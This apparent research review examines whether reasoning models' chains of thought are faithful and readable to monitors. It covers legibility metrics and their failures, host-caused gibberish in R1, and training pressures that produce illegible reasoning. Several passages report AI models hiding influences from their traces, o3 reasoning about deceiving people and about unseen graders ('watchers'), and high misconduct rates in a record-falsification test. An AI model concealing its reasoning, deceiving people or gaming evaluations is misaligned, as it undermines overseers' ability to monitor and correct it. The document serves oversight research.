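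- Models follow hints without saying so. When researchers put an answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.
- Models correct errors silently. One trace gives a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment.
- Models describe methods they didn't use. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by something like a lookup table, but explains the sum as carrying digits.

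They also say we should expect this because a language model computes along many routes in parallel, and a sequence of sentences can describe at most one. If the model can find √144 both by recall and by calculation, removing the calculation from the text won't change the answer.

The best-known reply, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, slightly predates their paper. Nostalgebraist argued that much of the research doesn't test faithfulness, because that would require knowing how the model actually reached its answer, and nobody does. Researchers instead test whether the answer depends on the trace alone. Faithfulness doesn't require this dependence, because on an easy question the trace and the answer can both accurately report the same prior computation. The dependence doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because a model could hide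 a different argument in the trace's wording.

nostalgebraist compares the alteration tests to a psychology experiment. Someone asks you which language people speak in Paris. A machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. Then it lets go, and you have to finish the sentence. If you say "French", the experimenter records that your reasoning was unfaithful. A model that ignores a planted mistake may just be refusing to repeat something it knows to be false, and larger models know more, which would explain why they look less faithful.

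This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about faithfulness from planted mistakes. Barez and colleagues partly concede it, warning that a paraphrased step may take the model outside its training, and they agree that a trace can affect the answer without being faithful. But the objection doesn't apply to the hints or the silent corrections, where the model wrote the whole trace itself. For omitted influences, nostalgebraist argues instead that people also leave out much of what affects their decisions, and nobody concludes that their explanations are worthless. That is reasonable for a casual reader but less reassuring for a supervisor, who may be reading the trace precisely to find the influence that the model left out.

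The positive argument for reading traces is that a model can do only a limited number of consecutive steps of computation before it has to produce a token, so a longer calculation has to pass its intermediate results through the text. nostalgebraist accepts that the text could carry these results in disguised form, and expects this if training penalizes a model for revealing its reasoning. Otherwise, ordinary language is easiest for the model to use.

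Most of Barez and colleagues' examples of parallel routes and undisclosed methods are problems like 36 + 59, which are short enough to avoid the bottleneck. The hints avoid it because they sit in the prompt, where the model can consult them at every token, so their influence never needs to pass through the trace. A model reviewing forty studies of iron supplements would probably have to write down what it found to combine the results. But if the user had mentioned hoping that the supplements work, the model could lean towards that verdict throughout the review without mentioning it.

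## Measuring whether a reader can follow the trace

A supervisor must understand a model's trace before they can find what the model left out of it. Whether they can understand it depends on the supervisor as well as the trace. A chemist who reads only English can't follow a correct derivation in Chinese, and a small monitoring model may fail to follow an argument that a frontier model follows easily. A legibility score therefore always depends on who is reading, even if the people reporting it don't specify a reader.

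Researchers have asked strong models to grade how readable a trace is, and to judge separately whether it is complete. They have also given part of a trace to a weaker model to see whether it could finish the task.

### Grading readability on a scale

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used the simplest method. He ran 14 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. He then cut their traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score each chunk for illegibility.

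His excerpts from DeepSeek-R1, all from a question about how many organic products a reaction can yield, illustrate the scale. A chunk with a score of 1 restates the question in ordinary English. At 5, stray words interrupt otherwise sensible chemistry, for example "benz Sibelius" in place of a molecule's name. An excerpt with a score of 8 begins "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

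Ten of the 14 were reasoning models. All of them except the six Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, then returned to normal English for the final answer. Traces became less legible towards the end and on harder questions. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote illegibly, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning was responsible.

He then tested whether the strange text helped QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. He cut each trace off where a chunk first scored 6 or more and made the model answer immediately. Wrong answers rose by 36%, and he concluded that the model made some use of the illegible part. But when the model attempted each question 100 times, legibility barely correlated with getting the answer right (0.061 on average), so the strange text was apparently no better than plain language.

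Commenters on Jose's summary objected to the truncation test because cutting at the first bad chunk also removes any sensible text that comes later. If a model wrote some nonsense, then "15 and 30 are in both lists", then more nonsense, the cut would remove the remark about the overlap, and accuracy would fall even if the nonsense did nothing. Jose got similar results with chunks of 500 characters, which makes it less likely that he was discarding sensible text within a bad chunk, but the test still removes any sensible text in later chunks.

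The model may also do worse simply because a truncated trace is unfamiliar, as with the deletions discussed earlier. One commenter suggested deleting only the nonsense and then retraining the model on the cleaned traces, and predicted that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for the most illegible traces, but he hadn't run the experiment.

### Rerunning the experiment through another host

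Anyone can download and run R1, so several companies host it. Jose used OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of these hosts, and his R1 requests went to Targon. nostalgebraist, whose defence of traces came up earlier, had used R1 a lot and found its reasoning long but fluent. He had seen similar gibberish before, but it came from badly configured servers and affected the final response as well as the reasoning.

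nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran Jose's code through another host, Novita. He used the same 100 questions, three attempts at each, and the same grader.

| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more (%) | 34.9 | 0.5 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more (%) | 20.3 | 0 |
| Right answers (%) | 36.6 | 40.5 |
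| Partly right answers (%) | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| Wrong answers (%) | 40.3 | 28.8 |

The Targon percentages are nostalgebraist's calculations from Jose's published data. Jose's paper gives higher figures, 45% and 29.4%, for the two cut-offs, but nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce them. Either way, the gibberish almost disappeared when the host changed.

The accuracy figures suggest that Targon was the host at fault. On the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, with an average illegibility of at least 7, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. A faulty server could easily make a model both less readable and less accurate. It's much harder to see how Novita could have damaged R1 in a way that made it clearer and better at chemistry. Both hosts apparently stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference.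 DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so neither host can be compared with an official version.

Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" in a comment. He accepted that bad server setups had contaminated his results and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He had relied on OpenRouter's labels to choose a host, and wrote that he should have tested how well R1 performed on each host. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is therefore much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it first appeared, at least for R1.

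Jose thought the QwQ results probably depended less on the host, though he wasn't confident. Bernick (2026), in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, supports him on this point. Bernick also reran the code and couldn't reproduce R1's gibberish, but QwQ's traces were about as illegible as before, or slightly more so. GPT-4o gave the original R1 traces much the same scores as it had the first time, so a change in the grader doesn't explain the difference in R1's results.

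QwQ's high scores therefore seem repeatable, but it is still unclear whether the model benefits from the text that received them. In a further test, Bernick gave QwQ complete traces and had it answer from them. Traces with worse legibility scores led to more correct answers, but this effect disappeared after controlling for trace length. Jose pointed out that illegible reasoning could help a model even if legible reasoning would help it more. nostalgebraist agreed, and the rerun didn't test this possibility.

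### What a grader counts as illegible

Bernick had several other models grade the QwQ traces with Jose's original prompt, and the grades differed significantly. A trace that one model graded as illegible could get a passing grade from another, so scores from different graders can't safely be compared.

Bernick searched GPT-4o's explanations and the traces for patterns that might account for its scores. Traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score. But when GPT-4o-mini translated a random sample of the foreign-language passages, it rated almost all of them coherent in context. Traces with many expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" also tended to score worse. Jose had received similar feedback that the grader was marking down reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

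A single number therefore covers at least three different situations. A supervisor can translate Chinese and read patiently through repeated backtracking, but may be unable to interpret "tot tern a and one". Backtracking is a particularly bad reason to give a trace a lower score, because reasoning models do it all the time. The "Wait" in the counting trace introduces its most important correction, and the trace is still easy to read.

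Bernick calls the Chinese text a confounding factor, which is right if the reader is another language model or someone who knows Chinese, but the text is illegible to a user who reads only English. Bernick recommends using graded scores to pick out traces for people to read, but advises against relying on the scores to explain why models write strangely or what they gain from it.

### Scoring legibility and coverage separately

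Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, define the reader as the person who asked the question, with no outside help. A grading model gives the trace two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether this person could follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning they would need to reach the model's answer. Coverage resembles the sufficiency score described earlier, but the grader only judges whether someone could reach the answer, whereas in the sufficiency test a model tries to reach it.

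The grader's instructions include worked examples, most of them about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. In every row below, the model gives the correct answer, 5.

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works through the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| The same reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| The arithmetic without the theorem | 4 | 3 |
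| Only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| A daydream about clouds shaped like 3² + 4² and a bird that sings about 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| The full reasoning, followed by a switch to an invented law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The trace in the last row gets full marks even though it ends up rejecting 5. Emmons and colleagues don't penalise contradictions because they want to know whether the trace contains the reasoning the model needed, so that a monitor could find it. Like sufficiency, the scores ignore whether the steps are true. A high score also doesn't show which steps the answer depended on, which Du and colleagues found hard to judge from the text.

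Under a special rule for multiple-choice questions, coverage is 4 if the model openly states that it guessed, because the trace accurately reports that there was no reasoning. A model could exploit this by working out the answer internally and claiming to have guessed, so Emmons and colleagues suggest checking that guesses are rare.

They tested the grader by damaging good traces. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a fictional language lowered the legibility score to between 0% and 50% of the maximum, and removing important steps lowered coverage. They then had two of Google's models grade traces from five reasoning models on hard science, mathematics and puzzle questions, with scores again given as percentages of the maximum.

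| Model that wrote the traces | Legibility, Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader | Legibility, Gemini 2.5 Flash as grader | Coverage, Pro | Coverage, Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

Emmons and colleagues see no substantial difference between the graders, and the averages are close. But Qwen3's distance from a perfect legibility score more than doubles between graders, from 2.7 points to 6.4. The graders also come from the same developer, so their agreement doesn't show that graders from different developers would agree.

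Coverage problems were more common than illegible text. The grader flagged GPT-OSS solutions that the reasoning never mentioned or supported, and Qwen3 traces in which the model seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess.

These scores cover only traces that led to a right answer. Emmons and colleagues excluded the rest because a hard question can confuse a model, and a confused trace may reflect limited ability more than a lack of openness. The exclusion helps separate openness from ability, but it makes the measure less useful for finding faults. In Jose's Targon data, 42 of the 60 traces with an illegibility of 7 or more had wrong answers, so this rule would have discarded at least 70% of the least legible traces. A supervisor without an answer key can't select traces this way, and may have more need to read the ones that led to wrong answers.

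A strong grader may fill in a missing step without detecting the gap. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the steps a trace has to spell out depend implicitly on the grader's ability. They also warn developers not to train models on the scores, since a model might learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

### Giving part of a trace to a weaker model

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, replace the grader's opinion with a test. They give a weak model the question and the beginning of a stronger model's trace, let it continue, and check its answer. They then repeat this with longer and longer portions. Their main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy along the way:

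transfer utility = (1/50) × Σ A(x), summed over x = 2, 4, …, 100

where A(x) is the share of questions the weak model gets right after seeing about the first x% of the trace, averaged over the weak models.

Suppose a weak model tends to count overlaps twice. It might answer 53 after reading 20% and 40% of the counting trace. At 60%, the trace includes the line about 15 and 30, and the model might answer 47 there and at 80% and 100%. With only these five portions, the trace would score 3/5, or 0.6. A trace that didn't mention the overlap until its final line would score 0.2.

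Two other scores measure how the weak model's answers change as it reads more of a trace. Second-order transfer utility is high if the points at which the weak model first succeeds are spread evenly over the length of the traces, and low if they always fall in the same place, such as the last line. The regression rate is how often reading further turns a right answer into a wrong one. For example, the weak model could switch to a wrong answer if it mistook the line "for a total of 53" for the final answer.

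The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles from the law school admission test (LSAT). They left out models such as GPT-5, whose developers show users only summaries of the reasoning. The weak readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion. These two models read only traces that ended in the right answer. The table averages the results over the three tasks.

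| Model that wrote the traces | Accuracy (%) | Mean trace length (tokens) | Transfer utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 4,312 | 61.2 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 58 | 5,716 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 4,767 | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 3,783 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 3,747 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 3,372 | 48.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 686 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 696 | 44.0 |
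| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 2,141 | 43.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68 | 3,099 | 43.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 1,462 | 43.0 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 960 | 41.8 |

According to the paper's summary, the highest-performing and the most efficient models rank lowest in transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B fits this description: it is the most accurate model, writes fairly short traces and ranks second to last. But Kimi-K2 and R1, the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, rank first and third. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is only −0.35, which could easily be chance with 12 models. The claim about efficiency has better support, because longer traces tend to help more (a correlation of 0.68), although Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces and ranked in the middle.

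Long traces might have an advantage partly because 20% of a long trace contains more text than 20% of a short one. When the researchers adjusted for length, the new ranking still correlated 0.73 with the old one. A weak model might also copy the answer without understanding anything. The counting trace, for instance, contains "47" before it ends. Transfer utility was slightly higher when the answer appeared earlier, as expected if models were copying, but the correlations were weak (0.12 to 0.27 in absolute value).

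The choice of weak model made little difference to the ranking. Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B ranked the 12 models similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.96, and a third model with 7 billion parameters produced a largely similar ranking. These results were more consistent than those from Bernick's graders, but all three readers are small language models, and Roytburg and colleagues didn't test human readers.

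A trace that helps a weak model finish a task may not help it find a mistake. To test this, the researchers gave the small models complete traces and asked whether the reasoning was correct. Some of the faulty traces contained natural errors and came from problems that most of the reasoning models had failed. In others, Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted an error and carried it through to the answer.

When Phi-3-Mini monitored traces on MATH, its precision (the share of flagged traces that were actually wrong) was higher for models with higher transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Phi-3-Mini's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of faulty traces caught, was 0.93 for planted errors and 0.80 for natural errors in Kimi-K2's traces. For GPT-OSS-120B's traces, the scores were 0.83 and 0.47.

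The pattern was weaker on LSAT and GPQA. With planted errors on LSAT, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. On GPQA, no relationship remained after the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that a small model can recheck arithmetic from the text but can't check a scientific fact it doesn't know. Even on MATH, the relationship depended on the monitor. For Llama-3.2-1B, higher transfer utility went with a lower F1 on planted errors (correlation −0.61).

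Roytburg and colleagues also found almost no relationship between transfer utility and the scores of a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. A developer who chose traces by those scores would therefore have little reason to expect them to be easier for a weaker reader to use.

### What to report with a legibility score

How legible R1's reasoning appears depends heavily on the method, so any one result could mislead. With the same code and grader, its mean illegibility was 4.31 through one host and 2.28 through another. Google's graders gave it at least 97.8% for legibility on questions it had answered correctly. Through another host, Fireworks AI, it ranked third of 12 at helping small models.

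Anyone publishing a legibility score should therefore describe the intended reader, including the language they read and how much they know. They should also name the grader, give its prompt, and state whether the score includes traces that led to wrong answers. They should report the model's host, numerical precision and sampling settings. Jose recalled that a low temperature, which makes word choice less random, also reduced the gibberish. Checking the model's accuracy on each host would have given an early warning about Targon.

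Publishing the traces also helps. nostalgebraist could identify the host as the source of the problem because Jose had released his code, the raw outputs and a record of which host had answered each request.

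## Why reasoning becomes compressed, hard to read or unwritten

A badly configured server probably explains most of the gibberish that Jose collected from R1. But DeepSeek and OpenAI have reported strange reasoning from models they ran themselves. Researchers have proposed several causes, most of them related to outcome rewards, which check only the answer. They have tested these explanations mainly on small models, because developers publish little about how they train large ones.

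### Outcome rewards and mixed languages

A check for the answer 47 gives the same reward whether the model counted in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two. DeepSeek built R1-Zero on a base model that had learned from text in several languages, especially English and Chinese, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the reason R1-Zero's traces mixed languages. The mixing may not have helped, but an outcome reward doesn't penalize it if the answer is still correct.

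When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward was the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. Its effect depended on the other attempts at the same question.

| Group | Attempt | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong | Right, all English | 2.00 | +1.26 |
| | Right, a quarter Chinese | 1.75 | +0.70 |
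| | Wrong, all English (two attempts) | 1.00 | −0.98 |
| All right | Right, all English (three attempts) | 2.00 | +0.58 |
| | Right, a quarter Chinese | 1.75 | −1.73 |

When two attempts fail, training still reinforces the mixed trace, but less strongly. When all four succeed, only the language reward differs between them, and training strongly discourages the mixed trace. A trace with a single Chinese word would get the same −1.73, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The language reward therefore matters most on questions where every attempt gets the same result.

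DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered coding scores and left mathematics scores about the same. It kept the reward because people find the resulting traces more readable. The drop might mean that mixing languages helped the model reason, or it might just result from training on two objectives at once.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that R1 still mixed languages despite the reward. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 mixed languages more than the models they were built from, at least when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. Forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved their answers to questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The paper suggests that mixing may be a useful adaptation, but this result shows the benefit of reasoning in a language the model knows well, which doesn't require switching languages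 mid-trace.

Newer models still mix non-Latin scripts into their reasoning. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, quote a measurement from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and were more common when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

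### Length budgets and terse text

Long traces take a lot of compute, so developers often penalise length. One might expect models to respond by inventing a shorthand, which could eventually become a language nobody else can read.

1a3orn looked for early signs of this in DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers used both a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. The test questions were puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its traces went on, the model dropped verbs and the spaces after commas, and shortened the animals' names. But the shortened names didn't reduce the number of tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, while "Cat" and "Ct" are one each. A passage with the abbreviations took 92 tokens, and the same passage with full words took 89.

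1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the hurried notes of people in its training data rather than inventing an efficient code. Some of the Chinese that occasionally appears supports this. In one trace, a character makes no sense but sounds the same as one that does, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically. These examples are good evidence of where the shorthand came from, but the length penalty could still have played a role. It could make a model favour the note-taking style because dropping verbs saves tokens, even if some of the style's abbreviations don't.

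A more direct test is to impose a budget and see what happens. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (January 2026) reports experiments from SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. The researchers used GRPO, typically with five attempts per question, to train two small models that DeepSeek had built to imitate R1. For the length experiments, they used the 7-billion-parameter model, a large set of mathematics problems called Big-Math, and a reward of the form

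reward = correctness − α × |budget − length|

where correctness is 1 or 0, length is the number of tokens in the response, and α sets how much a deviation costs. The prompt also told the model its budget.

| Budget | Length after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens on some problems, 500 on others | About 270 tokens on the 10-token problems | 86.5% with the 10-token budget, 88.8% with the 500-token budget |
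| 50 tokens on every problem | Often exactly 50 tokens | Fell as the model came to guess most answers |
| Gradually reduced, with no penalty inside a window | About 180 tokens | 47%, down from a peak of 80% |

The model trained on a 50-token budget mostly stopped doing useful calculations. In one problem, runner A finishes 200 metres in 18 seconds, 7 seconds ahead of B, and the question is how many metres ahead A is at the finish. B takes 25 seconds, which is 8 metres a second, so the correct answer is 56 metres. The model wrote that the times are known, wrote twice that the result is 14 metres, and answered 14. With a 500-token budget, the model sometimes filled the space with an invented second problem.

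GRPO could help explain why the model prioritized length over accuracy. If all five attempts at a hard question fail, they get the same correctness reward, which cancels out of the advantage. Only their lengths then affect the advantage, so training reinforces whichever wrong answer is closest to 50 tokens.

The researchers hoped to produce compressed reasoning that still worked, but found no good examples. They see this as some evidence that length budgets are fairly safe, but say larger models or better reward functions might succeed. A small model that can't fit a calculation into 50 tokens can do little but guess, while a frontier model might do part of the calculation internally, which could explain GPT-6 Astra's compact traces.

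Pressure to write more can also make text strange. A commenter on the SPAR post was training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events, and its traces kept getting shorter because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. The commenter then penalised the model for straying too far from a target length. With a target of about 600 tokens, the traces looked normal. At 1,000 they contained strange language, and at 1,600 they were complete nonsense. The commenter's explanation is that a model forced to write more than it can use will add filler that doesn't harm the answer. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote.

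### Useless text that training reinforces

GRPO rewards whole traces, so a model can learn useless patterns along with useful ones. Another commenter on 1a3orn's post, who had written about the idea before, calls this "vestigial reasoning".

Suppose a model gets four out of eight attempts right, and a meaningless word happens to appear in three of the right attempts and one of the wrong ones. Training then makes the word more likely. Over many groups of attempts, such changes should roughly cancel out, as they do for checks that never catch anything. But a word that becomes common by luck can stay common, because rewarding answers doesn't make the word less likely again.

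The SPAR researchers produced a lot of this kind of text by raising the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives a 99% probability to the sensible next token and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 10,000 junk tokens, it writes junk 1% of the time at temperature 1 and about half the time at temperature 1.5. If the model still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the junk too.

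The researchers trained on GSM8K at a temperature of 1.5, with a small extra reward for unpredictable output (an entropy bonus). In several runs, accuracy rose or held steady while odd tokens became more common. In one trace, the model correctly calculates that someone who needs $560 and earns $80 a week must work for seven weeks, but fragments of code, symbols and words from several languages interrupt the sentences. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the entropy bonus, the model produced little or no odd text on GSM8K.

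On about 64,000 problems from Big-Math, the odd text appeared at a temperature of 1.5 even without the bonus. The model had learned to write some of it, and still did so when the researchers later sampled at a temperature of 1. Most of the odd text replaced filler words. In an arithmetic problem about walnut trees, for example, one line of the trace begins "FFFFFF need to find", where "FFFFFF" takes the place of "I" or "We".

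In another set of experiments, the researchers varied the coefficient of the KL term from −0.1 to 0.1. This term measures how far a model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and developers normally use it as a penalty to keep the model close to where it started. A negative coefficient instead rewards the model for moving away. Models trained with a negative coefficient often kept their accuracy and wrote a normal solution, then added hundreds of repeated symbols at the end, which increased the divergence without affecting the answer. With a temperature of 0.3, models often stayed fully legible despite the same reward.

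In almost all of these traces, the reasoning needed for the answer still appeared in plain language. The models also couldn't explain the odd tokens when asked, though a model might use text it can't explain. Small-scale attempts to produce reasoning that is both illegible and useful have so far generally failed.

Some of these tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", turned up in several runs with different random seeds. Chance alone would probably have favoured different words each time, so something about the original model seems to make certain tokens easier to adopt. The researchers suggest checking how likely the original model was to write them.

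Simply deleting the odd text would leave the model with an unfamiliar trace, as discussed earlier. The SPAR post credits the researcher Fabien Roger with a better test of whether the text is useful, similar to the one that a commenter proposed for Jose's traces:

1. Collect a set of traces that contain odd text.
2. Make a second set with the odd text deleted.
3. Train one copy of the original model on each set.
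4. Compare their accuracy on new questions.

If both copies do equally well, the odd text was probably vestigial. If the copy trained on cleaned traces does worse, the text was probably useful, provided the editing didn't remove sensible reasoning by mistake. The test could also miss a use that the first model had learned but the copies couldn't pick up from examples.

The SPAR researchers didn't run this test. A commenter on their post predicts that useless text will eventually become useful, because training would reward a model for using text it already writes. If so, gibberish would be harmless in short experiments, but the answer might depend on it in longer ones. The SPAR results neither confirm this prediction nor rule it out.

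### Words that change their meaning

The best-known examples of strange reasoning come from OpenAI's o3. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published reasoning traces from tests of whether models would deceive people. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a trace in which o3 decides to lie about scientific data: "We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* acknowledges that these test results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

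The odd words appeared in more than a few selected traces. According to a commenter on 1a3orn's post, the study found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning about graduate-level science questions as in ordinary web text. Unusual words were more common on those questions than in the deception tests, which makes it less likely that o3 used them specifically to hide bad intentions.

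In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked at where in training some of this vocabulary came from. They studied checkpoints, saved copies of the model, from when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to make o3 more capable and hadn't yet trained it for safety. They focused on metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone might be grading or watching the model.

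Over this stage, o3 used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to mean graders or overseers outside the scenario it was working on. It used "Redwood", the name of a safety research organisation, more often than "OpenAI", and applied it loosely to deception, evaluation and alignment. The researchers had to read many traces by hand to spot these uses. A supervisor searching for words such as "grader" would have missed them, and a reader who took "scoreboard" literally might have misunderstood a grammatical sentence.

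In the forum dispute under 1a3orn's post, Schoen, who worked on both studies, argued that outcome training makes words drift in meaning unless developers act to prevent it. He warned that a model's reasoning could become like someone's private notes, which contain ordinary words but make little sense to anyone else. He didn't claim that models invent a whole new language.

Schoen explained repetition such as "disclaim disclaim" differently. Checkpoints from before safety training showed much less of it, so he attributed it mainly to the later stage in which OpenAI trained o3 on examples of reasoning about safety rules. The repetition and the unusual use of "watchers" in o3's traces may therefore have different causes, so evidence that the repetition is useless doesn't show that "watchers" is useless too.

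1a3orn accepted that o3 often used strange words, but thought this was probably a flaw in OpenAI's training that a better method would remove. 1a3orn also saw little significance in a new use of "watchers", since people coin jargon all the time. GPT-5 models share some of the odd words, but 1a3orn suspected that OpenAI had trained them partly on o3's traces. If so, the later models aren't independent evidence of a general tendency.

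nostalgebraist, whose rerun of Jose's experiment came up earlier, thought that o3's reasoning was far stranger than that of any other developer's models, even before its safety training. Several of those models were more capable or had probably gone through more reinforcement learning. If outcome training naturally produced reasoning like o3's, at least one of these other developers should have ended up with something similar. nostalgebraist expects legibility to depend on details of the training and on the kind of traces a model starts from.

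Claude models' traces were notably more legible than R1's in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which makes Claude the obvious counterexample to drift by default. Schoen objected that Anthropic had applied training pressure to Claude's reasoning. According to nostalgebraist's account of Anthropic's statements, the company rewarded models directly for their chains of thought until Claude 4.5, and later models still learned from earlier models' traces. Claude's readable style could therefore come from that pressure or from a good starting point.

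nostalgebraist complained that Schoen's view seemed to fit any result, since an illegible trace would support it and a legible one could always be attributed to an undisclosed countermeasure. Schoen replied that R1-Zero had been hard to read until DeepSeek intervened, and that the others were relying on their impressions of a few models. The argument stalled there. To make progress, someone would need to train the same model with and without supervision of its reasoning, and track what its words refer to throughout.

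The checkpoints are the strongest evidence on either side. They show that words changed meaning during the training of at least one frontier model, but not that this happens by default. Readers' unfamiliarity with a model's style is a good explanation for DeepSeek's clipped notes but a much weaker one for "scoreboard", because o3's own use of the word changed.

*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* also suggests that o3's traces may have become obscure because OpenAI had penalised some of the reasoning in them. The post gives no direct evidence of this, and notes that OpenAI never explained the traces. A commenter on the post pointed out that o3 was more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one comparison of models at maximum reasoning effort, even though Claude's prose was much cleaner. So a monitor can sometimes predict a model's behaviour well from text that is unpleasant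 to read.

Reasoning can also disappear from a trace. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming fell from 54.9% of traces at the end of capability training to 2.7% in the released model, while the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They couldn't yet tell whether the released model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or was still reasoning about who was watching without writing it down.

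### Reasoning that moves into internal states

Opaque serial depth puts a number on the bottleneck described earlier, which forces long calculations into the text. It is the length of the longest chain of computations that doesn't pass through something a person could read. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the measure, and Redwood Research, the organisation whose name o3 used so freely, published a more exact version in 2026. It gives this approximation for a standard model:

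depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ w + log₂ n + 17)

where w is the number of values in each hidden state, n is the number of tokens in the context, and the logarithms are rounded up. For an imaginary model with 60 layers, 8,192 values per hidden state and a context of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Here is what different changes would do to it.

| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
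| Standard model, writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 5,160 |
| The same model with twice the context | 5,220 |
| Looped model, runs all its layers twice for each token | 10,320 |
| Latent-reasoning model, feeds its hidden state back in 1,000 times | 5,160,000 |

A standard model's hidden reasoning doesn't get deeper as it writes more tokens, because each token makes the reasoning visible at that point. In latent reasoning, the model's last hidden state becomes its next input directly, without being turned into a token, so a thousand steps form a single chain with no visible tokens in between.

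A high depth means that a model could do a lot of reasoning without writing it down, but doesn't show that it does. The text can also be unreadable when the depth is low, because Redwood counts tokens as readable if they got their meanings from ordinary pre-training text, even if later training has made the model write gibberish with them. Redwood chose this definition so that developers can calculate the depth of a design before training it. The measure therefore can't detect language mixing, private meanings or filler.

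According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown little in recent years. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. Kimi-K3, a leading open model, departs from the standard design with a component that passes hidden information from token to token. Redwood considers this a moderate increase in depth and somewhat concerning. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, which revises a whole passage in repeated steps, also departs from the standard design. It carries hidden states from one step to the next alongside the text, so its depth is much higher.

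GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of OpenAI's earlier models. Redwood describes the cause as unclear, but considers the public evidence consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant factor. This explanation is a conjecture about Astra's design.

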